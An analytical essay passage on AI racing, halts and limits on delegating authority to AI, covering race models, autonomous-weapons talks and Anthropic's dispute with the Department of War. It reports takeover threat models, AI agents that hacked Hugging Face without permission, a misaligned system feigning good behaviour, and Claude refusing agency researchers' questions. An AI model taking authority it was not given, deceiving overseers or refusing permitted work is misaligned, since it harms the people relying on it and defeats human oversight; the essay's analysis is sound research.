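The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept the same assumptions at first and then question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A country whose AI is one generation ahead might not be able to dominate its rival. It might need a lead of fifteen generations, which the rival could prevent by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can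 stop the best-funded state attackers. A sudden acceleration in AI progress might open a large lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage.

They count five kinds of catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, so the term covers more than extinction:

- Misaligned AI systems take over.
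- Somebody uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival's AI project.
- Rapid disruption weakens one institution after another until society collapses.
- People hand over power gradually to AI systems that each do what their users want.

Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first of these problems. A government with perfectly obedient AI could still be attacked by a frightened rival, and its companies could still replace their managers with AI one by one. Laws, treaties and new institutions might help with the others, but they take time, and better AI can speed them up only a little.

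Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a race would make it harder to use AI systems for safety research. If a race makes AI progress twice as fast, each generation of systems is in use for half as long, so researchers have half as much time to study it and use it in their work. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become much less useful, because a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from learning that it should.

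They summarise their argument in a series of payoff tables for two countries. The figures below are for one of them.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
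| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, but the order in the third row gives a country no reason to hold back. If its rival holds back, the country does equally well either way, and if its rival races, it does better by racing. Only the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and less fear of war, make restraint the better choice. With the final numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do so. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on cooperation working. Elsewhere, though, they may overstate the value of racing, because they subtract the risks only when both countries race, and a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI.

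They take no position on whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They deny that any country can be certain of this, partly because American racing would itself give China a reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

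Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to build a long lead, use part of it for safety work and then offer China terms. His plan works only if China does not attack while the lead is growing, and if the United States can then intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship, but an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States. He also assumes that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety work, but Rendall and colleagues see little concern about alignment in the Trump administration. This last objection is the most damaging to the safety argument, because a lead reduces the risk of extinction only if it is used for safety work.

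### If no developer could keep control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think it hardly matters which country wins. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they think people would by default lose control of superhuman AI, whoever built it, and that this would threaten humanity's survival. Their claim is about systems made with methods like today's. The publisher of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes superintelligent AI as a "global suicide bomb" and says the two want development to stop immediately. If they are right, refusing to give a superintelligent system authority would not help much, because it could take whatever people withheld.

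Their view changes the earlier comparison between handing over control and refraining. If either side's handover is certain to cause extinction, going ahead has an expected harm of 1, and refraining has an expected harm equal to the probability that the rival goes ahead. Refraining is therefore never the worse choice, however likely the rival is to go ahead. The harm of losing to the rival no longer matters, because nobody would survive to suffer it.

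The same comparison can favour restraint at much lower levels of risk. Suppose both sides' systems are equally dangerous, the rival is 90% likely to go ahead whatever we do, and losing is a fifth as bad as extinction. Refraining then causes less expected harm if each side's systems have more than about an 18% chance of causing extinction. If losing is half as bad as extinction, the threshold rises to about 42%. These figures do not apply to people who think a careful developer's systems would be much safer than a careless rival's.

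Yudkowsky and Soares reject that exception, but a Lawfare review of their book calls their thesis unproven. It identifies three open questions that bear on their conclusion: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. If alignment is difficult but possible, a careful developer has better odds than a careless one, so it matters who builds superintelligence. If a misaligned system tried to take over and failed, people would have a warning. And before superhuman AI exists, weaker systems might help with safety research or cause accidents that persuade governments to act. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires much less certainty about these questions, since they take no position on how likely people are to lose control.

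*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, and check that its members complied. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

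### Doing without one combination of abilities

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would allow much AI development to continue. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, distinguishes three properties of AI systems. Autonomy is the ability to act without much human direction. Generality is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including new ones, and intelligence is competence at those tasks. Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans, because he thinks they could replace people altogether. He doubts that anyone could use such a system to gain power, and writes that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it."

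Aguirre would keep what he calls Tool AI, systems that lack at least one of the three properties and that people can reliably control. A system that balances an electricity grid may be autonomous and highly competent, but it can do nothing else. An AI research assistant may have expert knowledge of every science but act only when a scientist tells it to. Aguirre expects these tools to provide most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster scientific discovery.

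This proposal is more relevant to handing over control than the others, because it treats autonomy as something developers can choose to leave out. That choice may be hard to enforce. As Aguirre explains, developers can make a model far more capable by adding software that lets it use tools, check its own work and cooperate with copies of itself. A company with a general and highly intelligent assistant could therefore make it autonomous without training a new model. When Aguirre was writing in March 2025, he thought autonomy lagged behind other AI abilities, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 needed little human direction.

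Under Aguirre's proposed rules, governments would measure the computing power that companies use to train and run models, and set hard limits on it, instead of relying on companies' promises about autonomy. Chips could enforce these limits with built-in security features like those in phones, and only a handful of firms make the specialised hardware. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would also be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while developers of safer tools would have some legal protection.

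The limit on running models could reduce the competitive pressure to remove human oversight. In the earlier supplier example, the manager's check became a serious handicap only once AI systems worked a hundred times faster. If the law prevents AI systems from working that fast, companies that keep the check can stay in business.

### Objections to a halt

Karnofsky's worry that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued applies to all these proposals. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that their system is safe, there is about a 65% chance that at least one makes the mistake and goes ahead.

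This is a good objection to a halt by one company or country, at least if care makes a large difference to the risk. It does not apply to a rule that binds everyone, which would also stop the developer that misjudged its own system. Most of the proposals discussed here are for rules of this kind, imposed by governments or agreed between them. Rendall and colleagues also recommend sharing the results of safety research, which a country can do without waiting for an agreement. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. But safety methods can also make AI more useful, and a rival might use that advantage to go faster.

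Other critics fear that enforcement would be as dangerous as a race. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman, who quote the article, think this would rarely be necessary because leaders who understood the dangers of a race would not want to cheat. That reply works for governments that share their analysis, but enforcement is most necessary against a government that does not, and such a government may not believe the threat of force either.

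Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. The sabotage could be covert or an open cyberattack, with missiles as a last resort. If projects became well defended against hackers and saboteurs, only the missiles would be left. A country might then attack a data centre because it was wrong about what was happening inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether this policy would make nuclear war more likely than a race to build superintelligence would. They prefer agreements enforced by inspections and economic sanctions, which are less likely to lead to fighting but may be too weak to stop a government that expects superintelligence to give it world domination.

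Enforcement could also threaten freedom at home. As long as superintelligence requires enormous data centres, inspectors can leave ordinary people alone. But the treaty drafted at MIRI would also forbid some research, so governments would have to watch what scientists study as well as what companies build. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Enforcing a halt would then require monitoring much smaller computers and many more people, which would start to resemble the total surveillance that Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

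The same trend supports the objection that a halt only postpones the choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this about deterrence, which they expect to slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. They still value the delay because it could give researchers time to improve alignment methods and governments time to negotiate. Aguirre also intends his limits to be provisional. He thinks humanity might later decide to build more powerful and independent systems, once it has the scientific knowledge and institutions to do so safely.

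Whether the later choice would be safer depends on what people do in the meantime. If safety research can make good progress with present systems, a ten-year delay could greatly reduce the risk. If it requires more capable systems, researchers might learn little in that time. Chips and algorithms would probably keep improving, so a race that began after the halt could move faster than one that began today. Without progress on safety, the halt would have to continue indefinitely to prevent the danger, and monitoring would have to become more intrusive as the computers needed to build dangerous AI became smaller.

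## The case for delegating within fixed limits

People who doubt that AI will cause extinction have little reason to accept the intrusive monitoring that a long halt could require. Many of them would still keep AI systems out of certain decisions, especially decisions to kill. They would allow a great deal of delegation but set out in advance what nobody may delegate. Someone who fears extinction can take the same position, provided the limits cover the most dangerous uses and people follow them.

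### Doubts about the extinction arguments

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them. A developer may improve a model within months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train staff, satisfy regulators and settle who pays when the model makes a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical fields to trail decades behind what the technology can do. They also doubt that exam and benchmark scores predict economic effects, because a high score shows that a method has improved but not that anyone can use it to do a job.

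If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have many years to decide how much authority AI systems get. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they added that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, rather than when a laboratory develops it. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and they think this is how it should be. For example, getting far better at predicting prices does not raise a trading program's spending limit, which its bank sets. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore recommends resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, as the main protection against catastrophe. It dismisses the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent.

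Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and ask how it could kill everyone. They reject the idea that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian period may have helped to cause a mass extinction, and many of the species that died out were probably more intelligent than plants. One species eliminates another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment.

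AI could take each of these routes only if people first made certain decisions, which Richards and colleagues call checkpoints. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A system could do without people only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres, and robotics is improving much more slowly than software. A system could kill on a huge scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that AI can control. AI could damage the climate by using more energy, but people decide whether to build the data centres.

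A superintelligent system might persuade people to build these things for it. Richards and colleagues answer that societies should develop software against AI manipulation and teach people to recognise it, as they do with phishing emails. This is the weakest part of their argument, because phishing still works on trained people and a superintelligence would presumably be better at manipulation than any human scammer.

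They do not claim that extinction is impossible. They think an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons could cause mass death, and that a flawed system of limited intelligence is more likely to do so than a superintelligent one.

### Whether people would stop at a checkpoint

A checkpoint lowers the risk only if people are willing to stop there, and the firms and armies that would have to stop are often racing each other. Suppose a path to extinction has five checkpoints, and people have a 50% chance of stopping at each. If the chances are independent, people get through all five without stopping about 3% of the time. If one military race decides the outcome at every checkpoint, the figure could be close to 50%.

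People may also pass a checkpoint without noticing, because automation is likely to arrive through many separate purchases rather than a single proposal to a government to automate its whole economy. A mining company will buy self-driving trucks one year and a port will buy automatic cranes the next, each for good commercial reasons. Richards and colleagues are right that the path is long, but there are few obvious places to stop when each step is a small purchase.

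Another objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits is that a capable system may take authority that people haven't given it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 had no permission to do so. A trading program that could steal a password might use it to raise its own spending limit. The Hugging Face hack is much weaker evidence against the checkpoints in *Noema*, because breaking into a company's computers is very different from running a copper mine.

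An AI system that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, but only until machines can replace them. This is compatible with Carlsmith's picture of a misaligned system that behaves well for years. Dependence does not protect people from a system that is indifferent to its own survival, or from one that helps a terrorist design a disease.

At least one high-stakes field did not take decades to adopt AI. The American military was already using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in classified systems when it fell out with the company in early 2026. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the military used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's models also supported American operations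 in the Iran war.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that officers who use a model to help them plan still make the decisions. They also have evidence of slow adoption elsewhere. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But average use is a poor guide to this danger because a few offices control the weapons.

Some readers came round to Narayanan and Kapoor's view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warned these readers that their thesis did not depend on how good any one model was. By the same reasoning, the stronger models released since do not refute it. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well explain the essay's popularity, but it is not evidence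 that the essay is wrong.

### Nuclear launch

Richards and colleagues expect wide agreement on at least one limit, that autonomous AI systems should have no part in the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Several governments have committed to part of this limit.

| Commitment | What it calls for | Whom it binds | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the United States, Britain and France for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons | The three governments, politically but not legally | Which actions are critical |
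| Statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China, politically but not legally | What counts as control, and how far AI may shape what leaders are told |
| US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year | AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action | The US government, as a statement of policy | What happens if officials ignore it |

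None of these commitments keeps AI out of nuclear command altogether. A president could have six minutes to respond to a warning from one AI system, choosing from options ranked by another. If the president then gave the order, a human would have made the decision, as Biden and Xi agreed in 2024. In 1983 a duty officer, Petrov, caught the Soviet warning system's error well before any decision to launch. The 2024 statement would allow AI to replace officers like him. The 2022 wording is better here because it also covers the information leaders act on.

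Russia joined neither international statement, and the Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system. The American law is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill in Congress would have cut off federal money for any system able to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

Verification would be difficult because satellites that can count missile silos cannot show what software does inside a command centre. However, this limit has an advantage over most others because leaders rarely want to give away the decision. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, the danger the dead hand was meant to address.

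### Autonomous weapons

American policy allows, under certain conditions, weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves once an operator has activated them. The Department of Defense sets the conditions in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

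The directive binds the Department, but the Department can rewrite it. It does not set one level of judgement as appropriate in every case, so an officer might approve every shot, or choose an area and a time and let the weapon find its own targets. Hegseth's AI strategy makes the rule less secure, because the board it created can waive non-statutory requirements.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, would forbid the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as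 the laws of war require. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest.

The draft is more useful where it lists ways to exercise that control. It says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. These measures would help against loss of control, but the draft only recommends them. Its prohibitions protect civilians and soldiers from unlawful attacks, so two automated armies might not violate them by starting a flash war in which they destroyed only each other's tanks and ships.

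The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at one of the group's last sessions that the definition covers any weapon capable of choosing its own targets, whatever its designers intended. When officers tell a weapon to attack any tank it finds, the weapon is choosing and the definition applies, but when they pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves.

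Turkey's delegate joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control. Russia's delegate later said that existing law was enough and that each state should decide how to exercise control, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

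Campaigners wanted the review conference in November to start work on a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for negotiations lasting one year. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding agreement. In a United Nations committee in October, 163 states had supported negotiations, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

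For now, therefore, the general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and no treaty specifically bans them.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Developers can also set limits, and Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War tested whether a developer could keep them when a government objected. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

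The government's position is that the law should determine how the armed forces use a product, and that its supplier should not. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. The Department also had a practical argument. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. It feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. (Anthropic later resolved the refusals.)

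Anthropic's case for keeping its limits is strongest on autonomous weapons. American policy allows them and no treaty bans them, so a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not have ruled them out. If Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use", it would have had to rely on the Department's own directive.

The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account.

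The Department's response went far beyond ending a contract. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government also told other federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with it.

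Hegseth had relied on two statutes for the designations, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Her order permanently blocked the wider measures but left the Department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

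The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the majority did not require a hostile motive. It also found that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what the company had said about AI safety. The Department had skipped a required procedure before the designation, but the majority considered the error harmless. The dissenting judge thought this statute, too, required malicious intent.

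Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the Department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's influence over Claude through training and possible updates. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court held that Claude's training could itself constrain military operations. A government could use the same reasoning to exclude any model that its developer has trained to refuse certain orders.

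Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of 20 November the court had not decided, but Morse thought it was likely to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Department has stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson confirmed (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

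Anthropic kept its two limits and says this cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford the loss because it raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, but a smaller company might have given in. The limits applied only to Anthropic's own models, so the Department can still build autonomous weapons with another company's AI. A developer's refusal therefore changes what the military does only if competing developers also refuse or have much worse products.

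### What a workable limit needs

A limit must be clear enough for both sides to recognise when someone has crossed it. Officials can argue indefinitely about whether a weapon allows "appropriate" human judgement. They would find it harder to argue about whether a drone had followed a rule to attack at most five armoured vehicles, all within ten kilometres of a given point, and shut down after thirty minutes. Precise rules can still be bad ones, and these numbers might suit one battle and be useless in the next. Even so, Anthropic and the Department would have had less to dispute if the contract had listed the military tasks it allowed.

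People also need a practical way to take the authority back. For a weapon, this could be a remote shutdown that works despite enemy jamming, or a timer that disables the weapon if it loses contact. For software an organisation uses every day, it means keeping staff and alternative systems that can take over. The Department of War gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Mondaq gives its final deadline as 30 September, almost seven months after the designation. The litigation may have caused some of the delay. But the Department wanted Claude gone, and Claude assisted its staff, whereas an AI system that had replaced the staff would take longer to remove.

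Finally, someone must be able to enforce the limit against whoever most wants to break it. A company has little power to enforce limits on the government that regulates it. Congress has more power, because it could ban a use of AI by statute and refuse to fund it, whichever developer supplied the system. Courts could then apply the ban, whereas in the Anthropic case they could decide only whether the Department had punished the company lawfully.

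Enforcing an agreement between states requires inspections and some penalty for cheating, and the current talks on autonomous weapons offer neither. Because the talks run by consensus, any of the 128 parties, including those with the most advanced weapons, can also block a binding agreement. States that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines, but it would bind only those that joined.

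These people and institutions all enforce limits against other people. No statute or contract would stop an AI system that could take authority people had refused to give it. Fixed limits on authority therefore depend on people being able to contain the system, and if systems become much more capable, people might have to limit their capabilities too.

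## Does competition really leave no alternative?

A company or country that limits what its AI systems can do may fall behind one that does not. Whether this makes restraint pointless depends on how rivals respond. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models and experiments, and past arms agreements offer some evidence too. Most of the research concerns how fast and how carefully to build AI, but it also applies to handing over control, because an organisation that stops reviewing its AI systems' decisions is giving up safety for speed.

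### How a race erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

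A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The table applies their formulas to a case in which complete safety sets a team back by the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams (μ = 1).

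| Teams | Hostility (e) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility makes a disaster more likely in every column. More teams usually do too, because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway and gives up little by taking risks. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, in which case extra teams make the race slightly safer. With μ at 4 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

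Surprisingly, it is dangerous for teams to know their own capabilities. Teams that know nothing about their own strength choose a moderate level of safety, whereas a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk by cutting safety. But once teams know their own strength, also learning their rivals' strength can reduce the risk, as it does in the table when hostility is 0.5.

If every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the level of hostility between teams. With a lead of 0.2 over a fully hostile rival, its safety level is only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the hostility doubles the safety level for the same lead, and the risk falls to 60%. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead gives a country room for safety work. However, the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety, which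 a real government might not do.

People in an experiment also took more risks when they were losing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their first choices also predicted their later ones, while their general appetite for risk mattered less. These findings come from exploratory analyses, so other researchers need to replicate them, and choices in a game may be a poor guide to what a defence ministry would do. If the findings carry over to governments, an American lead could make the United States more careful and China less so.

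### When each side prefers restraint

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team races and chooses only how careful to be. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a probability x, less than one half, of building AGI first. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe.

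A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by accelerating. If it is less than c, they are in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, also called a stag hunt, and each prefers restraint if the other holds back. With the table's invented values (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25), accelerating alone is worth 2 before the cost of a catastrophe.

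| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | Stag hunt (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a normal pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

In a stag hunt, a country should still accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate, so restraint is not guaranteed. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than two-thirds. If the expected loss from a catastrophe rises to 10, that threshold falls to one-fifth. A country that takes the danger more seriously therefore needs less confidence that its rival will hold back.

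Abraham and colleagues assume that a catastrophe is no more likely when both countries accelerate than when one does. Under that assumption, a country can't reduce the risk by holding back once its rival is accelerating. But if the second country to accelerate added more than 2 to the expected loss, it would do better to hold back even if its rival didn't. That could easily be true of handing over control, since a flash war requires automated forces on both sides.

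*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, models two countries deciding whether to build superintelligence when they might lose control of it. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one builds it and keeps control, that country gains and the other loses. If that country loses control, both suffer the same disaster, probably extinction. When the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control passes 10%. When it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

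This model also determines how much the countries must trust each other. The figures below assume that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, and that losing control is nine times as bad.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Which game it is | How likely the rival's restraint must be before restraint is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No probability is high enough |
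| 11% | Stag hunt | 90% |
| 20% | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | Stag hunt | 11% |

Hunter Ash, quoted in the post, thinks a treaty could work only if the risk were well above 50%. He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI is the same as firing it. If a rival built an aligned system in secret, it would be too late to respond. Ash's 50% threshold is right only for someone who thinks losing control is no worse than winning is good. His fear of a secret project is reasonable, however. If losing to a rival is five times as bad as winning is good, the trust a treaty needs at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 71%.

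Ash's comparison with nuclear weapons also depends on whether people can build a powerful system without giving it control. If they can, building the system and "firing" it are separate acts, so a country could keep up with its rival's research while still requiring human approval. But if a superintelligent system could simply take control, he is right that building it is the decision that matters.

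One reader of the post objected that a leader might value winning far more than the post assumes, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death. This would raise the risk threshold. A leader who thought winning was as good as extinction was bad would be in a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 50%. Most voters don't have such a leader's chance of controlling the system, so they might well choose differently.

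*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risks to race models could create conditions for cooperation. These results depend largely on how severe the risks are assumed to be, so a government that puts the chance of losing control at 1% can accept the mathematics and still race.

Abraham and colleagues also extend their model to a series of rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating alone gains 1. Suppose each country must choose one pace for the whole race, and the normal pace earns 0.1 more than accelerating in each round before AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then stable only if AGI has less than about a 9% chance of arriving in each round. In practice, accelerating may well earn more, since better AI systems sell. Restraint then depends on each country threatening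 to speed up if the other does, and that threat is less effective when one round of cheating could decide the race. The best time for an agreement is therefore before either country thinks it is close to AGI.

Countries also have options besides racing or holding back. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. If this worked, falling behind would do less harm, so a country would have less reason to hand control to AI systems to keep up. The strategy would help little if a rival lost control of its own AI.

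### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American supporters of a race usually have China in mind. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, rejects the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this idea is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he says that China's AI strategy puts long-term development first.

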